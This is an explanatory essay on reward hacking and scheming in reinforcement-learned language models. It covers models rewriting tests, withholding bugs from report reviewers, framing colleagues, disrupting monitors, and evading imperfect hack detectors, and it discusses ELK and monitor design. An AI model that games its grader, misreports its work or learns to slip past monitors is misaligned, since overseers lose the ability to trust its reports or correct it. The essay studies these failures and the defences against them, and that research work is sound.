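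The three premises of the expectation are enough to predict that a model will form a habit. Predicting reward-seeking also requires arguing that the model will form beliefs about its grader, and that training will favour acting on those beliefs over simpler habits that earn the same reward. Scheming also requires the model to have a goal that reaches beyond the current task, understand that training could change that goal, and expect that behaving well now will protect it.

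### Working out what the grader wants

In her 2022 essay, Cotra argues that training would favour models that work out what graders reward. She imagines a company that takes only simple and obvious safety measures while training a model called Alex on many kinds of difficult task, with much of the reward coming from human ratings. Alex becomes able to do scientific research on its own and understands its training about as well as its engineers do. Cotra expects it to start "playing the training game", which means making its behaviour look as good as possible to the raters and knowingly disregarding their intentions whenever that would earn more reward.

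This strategy is useful because raters make systematic mistakes. When a rater believes something false, Alex scores better by agreeing than by correcting the mistake. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s and Alex discovering that the Earth goes round the Sun. Raters may also notice a supply chain's daily efficiency more readily than its ability to survive a rare shortage, so Alex can raise its score by improving efficiency at the expense of resilience.

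Alex learns about graders as it becomes useful. Its developers want it to do machine learning research, so it has to understand how training works. They tell it that it is an AI model, and from their ratings it can learn what they like and what they fail to notice. A very capable model will therefore plausibly know how to play the training game, but a model can know a strategy without using it, as EleutherAI's experiment with its modified Qwen model showed.

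The company could hire more careful raters, set traps for dishonest behaviour, or penalise each kind of bad behaviour once it was discovered. Cotra thinks that these measures would change which behaviour earns the most reward, but that Alex would still play the training game. Straightforward honesty could at best earn as much reward as playing the training game, and only if training contained no situation in which Alex could tell that dishonesty would earn more.

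Cotra mainly compares playing the training game with being honest, but playing the training game also competes with narrow habits. Suppose that 5 of every 100 training environments have flawed graders, each with a different flaw, and that exploiting any of them earns 0.4 more reward than honest work. A habit that exploits one flaw earns this extra reward in 1% of tasks, so its average advantage is 0.004. A general practice of working out what the grader will accept earns it in all five flawed environments, so its average advantage is 0.02. If the two start out equally common, the general practice takes over about five times sooner under plain policy gradient than the narrow habit would.

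But the model will learn a habit first if that habit starts out more than five times as common as the general practice, and once the model has a habit for each flaw, the general practice earns no extra reward. If 500 environments each had a different flaw, the model could learn the general practice first even if that practice started out almost 500 times less common than each habit. So Cotra's argument is strongest when graders have many different flaws or new flaws keep appearing, and weak when a model can get nearly all the available reward by learning two or three tricks.

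Cotra leaves open whether Alex would end up wanting reward. She thinks it might have a complicated set of motives, and might even want to help people. But acting on that wish straightforwardly would have earned it less reward, so a helpful Alex that kept its goal through training would have played the training game too, and its behaviour would have looked the same. In her scenario the motive hardly affects the outcome, because once people can no longer follow what Alex is doing, taking control would let it secure future reward or freely pursue whatever other goals it had.

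### Counting the possible motives

If several motives lead to the same behaviour in training, the reward can't determine which one the model ends up with. Some researchers have tried to settle the question by counting how many sets of desires fit each kind of motive. Mark Xu's *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* gives an early version of this argument (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent). It compares the reasons a model might optimise for its training objective to three ways of following the Christian God. Jesus wants the same things as God. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible tells him. Blaise Pascal obeys because he expects to go to heaven. Only one set of desires would make someone a Jesus and few would make someone a Luther, but anyone with Pascal's beliefs could become a Pascal, whatever they wanted from heaven.

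The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a fuller version of this argument in his report *Scheming AIs*. Suppose a model is rewarded for collecting gold coins in training. It could earn a high reward because it wants the coins, something that nearly always comes with the coins, or the reward itself. Each of these goals is fairly specific. But a schemer, which collects coins only to get through training, could want almost anything in the long run, such as paperclips, staples or happiness. Far more of the possible high-scoring models are therefore schemers and, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

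The last step treats training as picking at random from all the models that score well. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't rely on it. He compares it to guessing where Bob had dinner by counting restaurants. A town might have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if Bob prefers Mexican food, he probably ate at a Mexican one. Carlsmith also points out that training can easily overcome a very large ratio of scheming goals to other goals. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, and each step of gradient descent could rule out half of the remaining candidates, 100 extra steps would make up the difference. A large training run might have a million steps.

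Carlsmith is persuaded by a looser version, which he calls the hazy counting argument. A model could become a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think that training will avoid them all. He admits that the argument is informal and unprincipled.

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn from examples. A network can fit its training examples and do anything on new ones, so the networks that fail on new examples vastly outnumber those that succeed. They describe a network trained on 992 examples of adding four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of rules that get all 992 examples right has more than 430 million digits. Nearly all of these rules fail on new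 problems, but the network still learned to add.

Networks can also learn solutions that fit their training examples but fail on new ones. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do this. The parameters of these networks were often very similar to those of ordinarily trained networks. In one comparison, the bad networks did little better than guessing on new examples, while ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy. Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't predict which model training will produce by counting the possible ones, and they put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

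Their reply defeats the strict argument, but some commenters on the post argued that the objection doesn't apply to a better way of counting. Training searches over parameter settings, and simple rules correspond to more settings than complicated ones. A count that weights each rule by its number of settings therefore predicts that networks will learn to add, but it doesn't settle whether schemers also get a lot of weight.

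Success on new examples is also weaker evidence against scheming than it seems. A test set exposes a network that has memorised its training data, but a capable schemer would pass any test it thought mattered. Its good behaviour would carry over to new examples until it had a chance to pursue its own goal.

An experiment with a simple game gives some evidence about which goals training produces. Researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right, whether or not the coin was there. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's post points out that moving the coin in about 2% of the training levels was enough to make the agent go for the coin. Training didn't produce any of the enormous number of strange rules that would also have fitted those levels. This supports Belrose and Pope's claim that networks have helpful biases,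 although the agent was far too simple to scheme.

If training favours simple goals, a schemer has an advantage because it can have whichever long-term goal is simplest, but Carlsmith's estimate suggests that this advantage is very small. If a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes about a million parameters. But a schemer also has to understand honesty in order to fake it, so it saves only the parameters needed to turn that concept into a goal. Picking one concept out of 2⁵⁰ takes about 50 bits, so if each bit takes one parameter, the schemer saves at most about 50 parameters out of a trillion. Scheming also requires extra reasoning about when to behave well and when to stop, which could easily outweigh that saving.

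None of this lowers the probability of scheming to 0.1%. Belrose and Pope would need good evidence that training disfavours schemers in particular to support a figure that low. They suggest that scheming takes long chains of reasoning that are hard for a network to carry out, and that networks tend not to change their behaviour dramatically in response to small cues. The first point is weaker now that language models write out long chains of reasoning before they act.

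For a language model, a better starting point for estimating the chance of scheming would be how often, before reinforcement learning, the model already reasons about protecting a goal from training. That frequency doesn't depend directly on how many possible goals, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, could motivate scheming. If the base model never reasons this way, there is nothing for the reward to reinforce.

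### What else changes when a model learns to hack

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave models knowledge of several hacks, either by describing them in the prompt or by training the models on synthetic documents about them. They then ran reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own production training. Models that learned to hack these tasks also behaved badly in unrelated tests. This is called emergent misalignment, because the bad behaviour goes well beyond what training rewarded. Training on the documents alone didn't have this effect, which suggests that the hacking was responsible.

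Researchers outside Anthropic couldn't tell whether this result depended on Claude or on details of the company's training. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, therefore repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models, Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion). The tasks were programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. A model could cheat by returning an object that compares as equal to anything, by ending the program with a success code before the tests ran, or by changing the test report.

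In one version, the prompt described the three hacks and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to hack anyway under most settings. In the other version, the prompt didn't mention the hacks, and the models learned about them from roughly 70,000 synthetic documents. Both Olmo models then learned to hack during reinforcement learning, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

Golechha and colleagues trained each model twice in the second version. The percentages of misaligned answers for the Olmo models were:

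| Model | General questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 65 |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 39 |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9 | 25 |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15 | 15 |

Most of the misalignment comes from the test about framing a colleague. On that test, two runs of Olmo 7B had misalignment rates of 65% and 39%. A control model trained in the same way with the hacks disabled also drifted towards misalignment, so it is less clear how much of the 65% is due to hacking. For Olmo 32B, the increase over its control was statistically significant.

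The documents may account for some of the rest. Unlike MacDiarmid and colleagues, Golechha and colleagues found that training on the documents alone made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B more misaligned, before either was rewarded for hacking. When they accidentally combined the documents with the prompt that described the hacks, all the models learned to hack, but GPT-OSS 120B became less misaligned than before.

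The replication confirms that models readily learn to hack when they know about the hacks, and gives mixed support to the claim that hacking makes them behave worse in other ways. Neither study gives much evidence that the models were pursuing reward. Nobody rewarded them for framing a colleague, so a model seeking reward would have no reason to do so unless it thought a grader would approve. Golechha and colleagues suggest instead that the model goes from doing bad things in training to acting as a bad character in general. If so, learning a rewarded strategy can change a model's behaviour well beyond that strategy without giving it a plan to obtain reward or evade its developers.

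Other results from the replication suggest that some of the hacking was a habit. In a few runs, the researchers added a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The models still learned to hack, but their written reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem, which they then didn't use in their answer. These models were also less misaligned in the other tests. Golechha and colleagues think that such models may simply have memorised the hack. With only three tricks to learn, memorising them is easier than working out what the grader rewards, and they suspect that a greater variety of hacks would produce more general reward-seeking. That prediction agrees with the calculation about the five flawed graders, but they haven't yet tested it.

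They did find a hint that a model's beliefs about oversight affect its behavior. When they told one of the misaligned models that it was being evaluated, its misalignment fell further than when they told it to act ethically. Either a model that pursues a grader's approval or a schemer might behave this way. But the effect was small, and the researchers tested only two models.

### Does the model follow its grader?

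Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, study reward-seeking directly. In one example, they asked a model saved late in its reinforcement learning for a random odd number. The prompt also contained what looked like stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4.

Such examples are hard to turn into a measurement, because a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down, and it may suspect that a note about a grader in its prompt is a trick. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs through training:

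1. Choose two interchangeable ways of doing a task, such as building a list in Python with a loop or with a more compact form called a list comprehension.
2. Train one copy of the model on invented papers, news articles and textbooks in which the grader rewards comprehensions and another authority, such as the user, prefers loops.
3. Train a second copy on documents in which these preferences are the other way round.
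4. Give both copies the same coding tasks, and subtract the second copy's rate of comprehensions from the first's.

The grader gap is the first copy's rate of using comprehensions minus the second's. If the first copy used them 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. The gap would be about zero for a model that ignored both authorities and negative for one that sided with the user. The conflict between the authorities matters because, if the documents said only that the grader liked comprehensions, the model might start using them on the assumption that users liked them too.

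Højmark and colleagues applied this method to several versions of a model saved during a reinforcement learning run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones, whether the opposing authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU regulation. When the researchers set these other authorities against each other, the gaps stayed comparatively flat and close to zero, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to whatever the documents told them.

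The gap also appeared in tests of honesty. In one, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then couldn't finish its task without it. In another, it faced negative consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The two copies' honesty differed slightly for the early version of the model and greatly for the late one.

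To check the method, the researchers tried it on models whose tendencies they already knew. They trained three copies of GPT-OSS 120B, each to please a different authority (the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership), and on short Python tasks each copy sided with its own authority. They also tested versions of GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack. The GPT-OSS version had an average gap of 86 points on comprehensions, compared with 33 for the original model. The Kimi version changed far less, and Redwood had already judged that it hadn't taken up hacking as strongly.

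The size of a gap is hard to interpret. The original model's gap of 33 points may mean that ordinary training had already made GPT-OSS somewhat reward-seeking. But a model could also reasonably treat a grader's preference as information about what counts as a correct program, which a regulation or a user's taste in loops doesn't provide. The change over the o3 run is more informative than any single gap, although the second explanation might account for part of it. That explanation fits the honesty tests less well, because the late version followed the grader even though the model's developer had explicitly asked for honesty.

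This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model more reward-seeking, though it comes from one run at one company. It doesn't show whether the model wanted approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, so it can't confirm or rule out scheming. Højmark and colleagues also summarise related findings that Anthropic has published about its own models. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Claude Fable 5 increasingly kept track of whether its environment could be exploited for reward, and this sometimes affected its behaviour. These findings are weaker evidence than the grader gap because a model can be aware of a grader and still ignore what the grader rewards.

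### From vulnerable environments to ordinary training

Of these studies, the o3 run is the closest to ordinary training, because nobody added loopholes or taught the model about hacks beforehand. But OpenAI's released models also go through safety training, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the reward-seeking would remain afterwards. Højmark and colleagues warn that such training may be hard to interpret. If developers penalise a reward-seeking model for lying, it might become more honest, or it might only learn that its grader currently rewards honesty.

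The experiments on emergent misalignment are further from ordinary training. Golechha and colleagues made every environment vulnerable to the same three hacks and trained their models on documents about those hacks without mixing in other text. A commercial developer would use many more kinds of task and would try to remove the loopholes. These differences probably weaken the effect, but real training also has loopholes, as Anthropic found when it checked its own environments. A real model could plausibly know about hacks too, because text about reward hacking is common on the internet and may well be in current models' pretraining data.

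Real incidents show that ordinary training can produce serious misbehaviour, though the motive is seldom clear. After its models attacked outside systems during security tests, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment that severe. Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on hackable environments, and that model's poor behaviour is good evidence that such environments affect behaviour. But a model might attack an outside system because it habitually tries everything until something works, or because it expects a grader to reward the result.

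Anthropic has since added a test in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text in a computer system, but because of a configuration mistake, it can succeed only by attacking systems outside those it has permission to attack. Researchers could combine a test like this with the method of Højmark and colleagues to help separate the motives, by teaching one copy of the model that the grader accepts such solutions and another that it rejects them. If both copies attacked the outside systems equally often, a habit would be the better explanation. If only the first copy did, the model would be following its grader. A schemer would follow the grader too, so to detect one, researchers would have to observe the model when it was convinced that nothing it did could affect its training.

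## What does the expectation ask of oversight?

Whatever a model's motive for exploiting a loophole, the reward comes from its overseer, the person, model or program that judges its behaviour. Overseers make mistakes, and some follow a pattern. If a model can raise its score by misleading the overseer, the argument for expecting it to learn useful strategies applies to that as much as to rewriting a test file.

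Suppose the coding model ends each task with a short report, and a reviewer who reads only the report sets the reward. When a repair is incomplete, the average reward is 0.2 if the report mentions the remaining bug and 0.7 if it doesn't. At first the model leaves the bug out of 5% of such reports, through carelessness. Under the replicator equation, it would leave the bug out of half of them after about six units of training, even if it never intended to deceive anyone.

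Engineers can detect edits to a test file by comparing versions. But when a report misleads the reviewer, the training log records a success, so engineers won't find the problem by checking the rewards.

The same problem arises when developers use AI agents to do research on AI safety. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation concentrates the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose reviewers catch 90 of the 100 mistakes in an agent's papers, and training against their verdicts removes nine tenths of the kind they catch but none of the kind they miss. That leaves 9 of the first kind and 10 of the second. The papers now contain 19 mistakes instead of 100, but reviewers who still believe that they catch 90% of mistakes would find 9 and conclude that about one remained, when in fact 10 would.

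### Knowing what the model knows

In 2016, Paul Christiano called the difficulty of judging such a model the "informed oversight problem". His example is an agent that learns to produce original art. The overseer can tell good pictures from bad ones, but can't tell an original picture from a copy of one it has never seen. If copying a good picture is easier than creating one, a reward for work that looks original will favour plagiarism.

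*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* describes the example with an essay instead of a picture. The agent has to write an original critical analysis, using a library for research. If the library has a million books, the agent needs only one of them to copy from, but the overseer would have to compare the essay with all of them. An overseer that checks 10,000 books at random catches 1% of the copies. If an undetected copy scores 0.9 and an original essay 0.6, copying scores higher on average unless a detected copy scores below about −29, and training would apply that penalty to only one in every hundred copies.

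Christiano answers that the overseer should know what the model knows. An overseer that could see which book the agent had consulted would need only one comparison. This is feasible if the agent looks books up while it works, because the overseer can keep a record. It is much harder if the agent read the book during earlier training, since its parameters don't contain a list of sources.

jessicat gives a condition under which the problem would go away. Let U(y) be the true value of an output y, and B(y) the reward that the overseer gives it. Suppose B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to the agent, which roughly means that the agent can't predict which way the overseer will be wrong. Then an agent that does its best to maximise B(y) is also doing its best to maximise U(y). General intelligence isn't enough to meet this condition. A brilliant overseer who hasn't read the copied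 book will overrate the essay, and the agent can predict that.

The condition concerns errors that the agent can predict, but training can also exploit errors that nobody has predicted. If a certain phrase happens to make a flawed grader give full marks, training will strengthen whatever produced the phrase, even if the model's reasoning was about something unrelated. An overseer that watches only for plans to mislead it would miss this. If training is gradual, the overseer could inspect successive versions of the model, find the last one it could judge reliably, and retrain from there. This works only if at least one of the intermediate versions looks wrong to the overseer.

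The model might also help with its own supervision. Taylor et al. (2016) describe informed oversight as the problem of training a system to take actions that help an intelligent overseer assess its performance accurately. For example, the essay-writing agent could list its sources. But the overseer has to judge the list too, and leaving out the copied book would raise the score for the same reason that copying did. So asking for explanations helps only when they are easier to check than the work itself.

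A cautious overseer could refuse to reward anything it doesn't understand. That would block many harmful strategies, but also useful ones that work for reasons the overseer hasn't discovered. A Go teacher who rewarded only moves with a familiar justification might have trained AlphaGo not to play Move 37.

Learning what knowledge a model contains requires less than understanding everything about how it works. Christiano gives the example of linear regression, which fits a straight line to data such as ice cream sales. The fitted line probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, although the user would have struggled to find the line by hand. Nobody has shown how to establish the same for a large network.

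### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, turn the problem into one about getting true answers from a model. They imagine the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but can't operate the machinery, so an AI system does it:

1. A model called the predictor takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
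2. People judge whether predicted videos look good, and another model learns to predict their judgements.
3. A search goes through many sequences of actions, and the system carries out one whose predicted video looks good.

Some sequences put a convincing fake on the pedestal or interfere with the camera. Their predicted videos show a safe diamond, so the search may choose them. But to predict those videos correctly, the predictor must somehow have accounted for the interference. Christiano and colleagues want to extract that information, and they call this problem eliciting latent knowledge.

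The obvious method is to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train it on simple cases, where people can be confident of the answer, and hope it would also answer truthfully in complicated ones.

Two very different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the situation into terms that people use and answers from that. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. In every case that people judge correctly, the two give the same answer and get the same loss. If thieves later replace the diamond in a way no viewer could detect, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

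Mistakes in the training labels would wrongly break the tie in favour of the human simulator. If people labelled 10,000 cases and got 50 wrong, a perfect direct translator would disagree with 50 labels and a perfect human simulator with none. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, because equal scores are already enough to make them distrust the method.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" develops its proposals as a game. A "builder" proposes a way of training the reporter, and a "breaker" looks for a plausible situation in which that training would produce a reporter that gives a clearly false answer despite having the information to give a true one. The builder may reply that the situation is inconsistent, or that training would favour the truthful reporter. If that fails, the builder has to propose another way.

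In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people who are watching, and then supplies the true answers. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, but a viewer considers only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates this viewer gets the answer wrong and loses score. A reporter that imitates a viewer who checks all hundred weaknesses would score perfectly, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

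The builder can then propose that AI assistants teach people more physics. The breaker replies that gradient descent may discover some facts about the world with less computing power than any process that explains them to people. The predictor could still know more than its overseers, unless developers used much more computing power on the explanations than on the predictor. Each proposal widens the range of cases that people can label correctly, and each time the breaker describes a reporter that imitates the best-informed human available.

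Christiano and colleagues write that it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find. They don't predict that training would produce the human simulator, but they write that "that possibility is enough to make us worried". Applied strictly, the planning rule requires the builder to prepare for any bad strategy that could score as well as the good one, and to give a reason to think that training won't produce it. A builder who can give such a reason wins the round even when the scores are equal, so Christiano and colleagues also examine ways of making training favour the direct translator.

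### Whether this standard demands too much

A breaker who only has to find another strategy that scores equally well can almost always find one. By this standard, nobody could trust the network in Belrose and Pope's addition example until someone had ruled out every wrong rule that fits its training sums.

The human simulator is a more serious alternative than an arbitrary rule about sums. People produced the labels by watching videos and forming beliefs, so imitating them is a natural way to predict the labels. A language model has also been trained extensively to predict what people will say. On the other hand, the predictor already represents what is happening in the vault, and extracting that information may be easier than simulating a viewer. Christiano and colleagues call it plausible at first sight that the simple method would work. How often it does is an open empirical question that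 their method isn't designed to answer.

They give two reasons for ignoring how likely a failure is. First, an approach that relies on people spotting a model's tricks might stop working, with little warning, soon after models surpass people in some area. Second, they find it quicker to improve proposals using simplified imaginary cases than to wait for experiments.

The standard suits choosing research problems better than choosing among existing methods. It rules out a method that would fail one time in twenty as well as one that would fail nineteen times in twenty, and a developer who has to train a model this year should care a lot about the difference. Christiano and colleagues seem to accept this, since they expect some of the simplest approaches to be part of practical attempts even though those approaches fail in the worst case.

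### Changing the environment, the reward or the lesson

Developers who already know about a loophole have easier options. They can repair the environment so that the exploit no longer earns reward. The developers of Maco-RL did this when they deleted the Git history that contained the official fixes, which made the argument's first premise false for that exploit. A repair keeps working however skilled the model becomes at the original exploit, but developers can repair only the flaws they have found. They can also order the training problems so that hacking starts later, as Deng and colleagues did, but the exploit still earns as much reward as before.

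Khalifa and colleagues compared several other responses in the Countdown-Code number game. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had hacked in nearly all its answers after training on contaminated demonstrations. All of the responses brought hacking below 20%, but they had very different effects on how well the model played the game:

| Response | What developers need | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
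| Remove the cheats from the demonstrations | A check of every demonstration, once | Rose to about 78%, the highest |
| Take 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 off the reward for a hack | A detector for edited files throughout training | Recovered and kept rising |
| Forbid editing the tests, mild wording | A line in the prompt | Settled near 40% |
| Forbid editing the tests, strict wording | A line in the prompt | Fell to zero |
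| Tell the model to exploit the loophole during training | A line in the prompt, removed afterwards | Fell early, then partly recovered |

Removing the cheats from the demonstrations makes the loophole less available, since the model never learns the habit that reinforcement learning would amplify. This was easy in this experiment because a program could check every demonstration before training began. For essays or medical advice, no program can identify exactly which demonstrations are honest.

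A rule against hacking in the prompt is the easiest response, but it is unreliable. Golechha and colleagues' models usually learned to hack despite such a rule. In Countdown-Code, the strict rule stopped the hacking but also stopped the model from solving the game. A team that measured only the hacking rate would have counted the rule as a success.

Penalizing detected hacks changes how strongly training rewards them. Khalifa and colleagues gave an honest solution a reward of 1, a failure 0 and a detected hack 1 − p, with p equal to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Even with the largest penalty, a hack scored 0.25, so a model that couldn't solve a game still did better by cheating than by failing. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a lone hack among 15 failures has the same advantage whether it scored 1 or 0.25. The penalty can work on games where some rollouts succeed honestly.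 If eight of 16 rollouts solve the game, one hacks for 0.25 and the rest fail, the hack has a negative advantage, about −0.5. To discourage hacking on games that a model can't solve, developers would have to make a hack score lower than an honest failure.

The penalties also reduced cheating on ordinary programming problems that were not used in training. As the penalty increased, the share of cheats among solutions that passed the visible tests fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval, and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode problems. But Khalifa and colleagues could catch every hack, because a model can cheat in Countdown-Code only by changing a file it should have left alone, and comparing the files reveals the change. Few graders outside such games can detect hacks so reliably.

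### Telling the model that the hack is allowed

The last row of the table describes inoculation prompting. Developers instruct the model to exploit the loophole during training, then leave the instruction out when they test or release the model. The method aims to change what the model learns from being rewarded for the hack, rather than to prevent the hack or reduce its reward.

Suppose a coding model rewrites its tests and earns a reward. If the prompt didn't mention rewriting tests, the update makes the model more likely to do it in ordinary circumstances, and perhaps more likely to ignore what the user wants in general. If the prompt explicitly allowed it for this exercise, the update can instead strengthen doing what the prompt permits. The reward is the same in both cases, so someone predicting from the score alone would expect the same result.

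In Countdown-Code, the hacking almost disappeared once Khalifa and colleagues removed the instruction. The drop in correct solutions is easy to understand, since a model that spends its training on cheating gets less practice at arithmetic.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used this kind of permission to counter the wider misbehaviour that followed hacking in their production environments. When the prompt presented hacking as acceptable, their models still learned to hack but largely did not misbehave on other tasks. Preventing the hacking also helped, as did making the later safety training more varied. After ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts, the models behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned when they worked as agents.

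These results suggest that a model can learn the expected strategy and the harm can still be avoided. But the developer then has a model that has practised the exploit many times. Instructing the model to hack also makes it try the exploit more often, as happened in EleutherAI's experiments. Inoculation therefore relies on the model learning to hack only when instructed to. If a user's request resembled the training instruction, the model might well start hacking again.

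To use the method, developers must also suspect a loophole, though they may not need to know exactly where it is. A general permission to do whatever earns reward could apply to flaws nobody has found. But it might also teach the model to act on such permissions in dangerous settings, so it is a poor substitute for fixing the flaws.

### Penalties from an imperfect monitor

Developers who can't recognise hacks exactly may use a monitor, a program that estimates whether a rollout is a hack. Wong and colleagues tested monitors while training Qwen3-4B, with ten runs of each setup. In their coding environment, a rollout earned 3 points for passing the tests, whether honestly or by rewriting them, and 0.5 for code that compiled. One kind of monitor was a probe, a small network that reads the model's internal activity. The other was a much larger language model that judged the output.

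Most runs still ended in reward hacking when training penalised whatever these monitors flagged. Honest performance finished slightly below its starting level with the probe and slightly above it with the language model as judge. In both cases it was far worse than after training in the same environment without the loophole.

Wong and colleagues then made artificial monitors by taking the true labels and flipping some at random. Artificial monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as the real monitors, although the real ones had been equally or more accurate before training. Random mistakes don't give the model a consistent weakness to exploit. If a real monitor reliably misses one kind of hack, however, the model should be expected to learn that hack. Training against a detector can also reward going undetected, and Wong and colleagues found that this risk grew as the monitor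 supplied more of the learning signal.

With random errors, the accuracy that a monitor needs depends on how well the model does honestly. Wong and colleagues calculate that with a 90% accurate monitor, a hack is worth 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25, if honest attempts succeed 35% of the time. A penalty of 3 points for each flag reproduces both figures. If a is the monitor's accuracy and s the honest success rate, the averages are then

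hack: 3.5 − 3a

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a)

Honest work earns more reward than hacking when the monitor's accuracy, a, is greater than 1 − s/2, where s is the share of problems the model solves. If the model solves 35% of its problems, the monitor must be right about 83% of the time. The required accuracy is 95% if the model solves 10%, and 60% if it solves 80%. The hardest training problems, where hacking already has the greatest advantage, therefore need the most accurate monitors. This fits Wong and colleagues' result about easier problems, which also held when they used a monitor.

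The calculation treats the monitor's accuracy as fixed, which is true of the artificial monitors but not of the real ones. Accuracy measured before training was a poor guide to how much a monitor would help. To estimate how a monitor will perform, developers need to test it on outputs from a model that has trained against it.

A more specialised probe did better. Wong and colleagues trained it on outputs from three earlier runs in which the model had learned to hack in the same environment. Used as a penalty, it suppressed hacking completely when they repeated those three runs and was highly effective in seven new ones. To use this method, developers have to let a few runs go wrong first and recognise the hacks in them, so it can't protect against a loophole the first time it appears.

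The lessons carried over to two other environments. In one, the model could gain by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis, and in the other by padding a biography with false facts. With better-designed monitors, some interventions brought the average hacking rate back to its level before training. This result is encouraging because these tasks are closer to ordinary chatbot use than rewriting tests is, but it comes from one 4-billion-parameter model that answered without written reasoning. Larger models may well be harder to monitor.

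### Checks that training never sees

Once a check affects the reward, the model is trained to pass it, so its results on that check become weaker evidence of what the check was meant to measure. Developers therefore have a reason to keep some checks out of training. The true reward in Countdown-Code, which was not used for training, is a small example. Without it, Khalifa and colleagues would have seen only a rising training score, and the runs that ended in hacking would have looked like successes.

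OpenAI applies the idea to the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In September 2026 it said that the graders in its training do not see this reasoning. The aim of such a separation is to keep the reasoning useful as evidence. If a grader rewarded reasoning that looked honest, a developer couldn't tell whether such reasoning reflected how the model had reached its answer.

The separation can't be complete because the same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so an update that changes the answers may also change the reasoning. Wong and colleagues cite research suggesting that penalties based only on outputs may make the reasoning less revealing too. Hiding the reasoning from the graders is worthwhile because it removes the direct pressure on the reasoning, but developers would still need to check now and then whether the reasoning predicts what the model does.

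Developers can also bring a hidden check back into training through their own decisions. Suppose nine in ten training runs produce a badly behaved model, such a model passes the hidden check 5% of the time, and a well-behaved model always passes. A team that keeps starting new runs until a model passes will get a badly behaved one 31% of the time. The first failure revealed a problem with how the team was training, and the team ignored it by repeating the run without changing anything.

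Using a failed check to look for the cause is safer. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview's notes to "the reviewer", and its response included changing the training environments. This still involves some selection, because the company would presumably have kept making changes until the notes stopped. But a few decisions by engineers select far less finely than thousands of updates that each reward a better result. A team can reduce the selection further by keeping one more check that nobody looks at until all training decisions are final.

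### What a failure to learn shows

Developers sometimes train a copy of a model to do something undesirable, such as misleading a particular monitor, to find out whether it can. If the training fails, they may conclude that the model lacks the ability. This conclusion relies on the expectation that a model capable of the strategy would have learned it in training.

The inference depends on the premise that training finds what a model is capable of, and treating that premise as certain makes it the universal claim. In Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not use the loophole until it had trained on demonstrations, although it could surely already write a function that always returns True.

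When training fails to bring out an ability, the failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks it if the same training usually succeeds with models that have it. Suppose a developer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model can mislead a monitor. If the training brings out the ability in only a quarter of the models that have it, a failure lowers the probability to 43%. If it brings out the ability in 95% of them, a failure lowers it to about 5%. All eight models in Countdown-Code were probably able to write the cheat, but reinforcement learning led only two of them to hack, which is closer to the first case.

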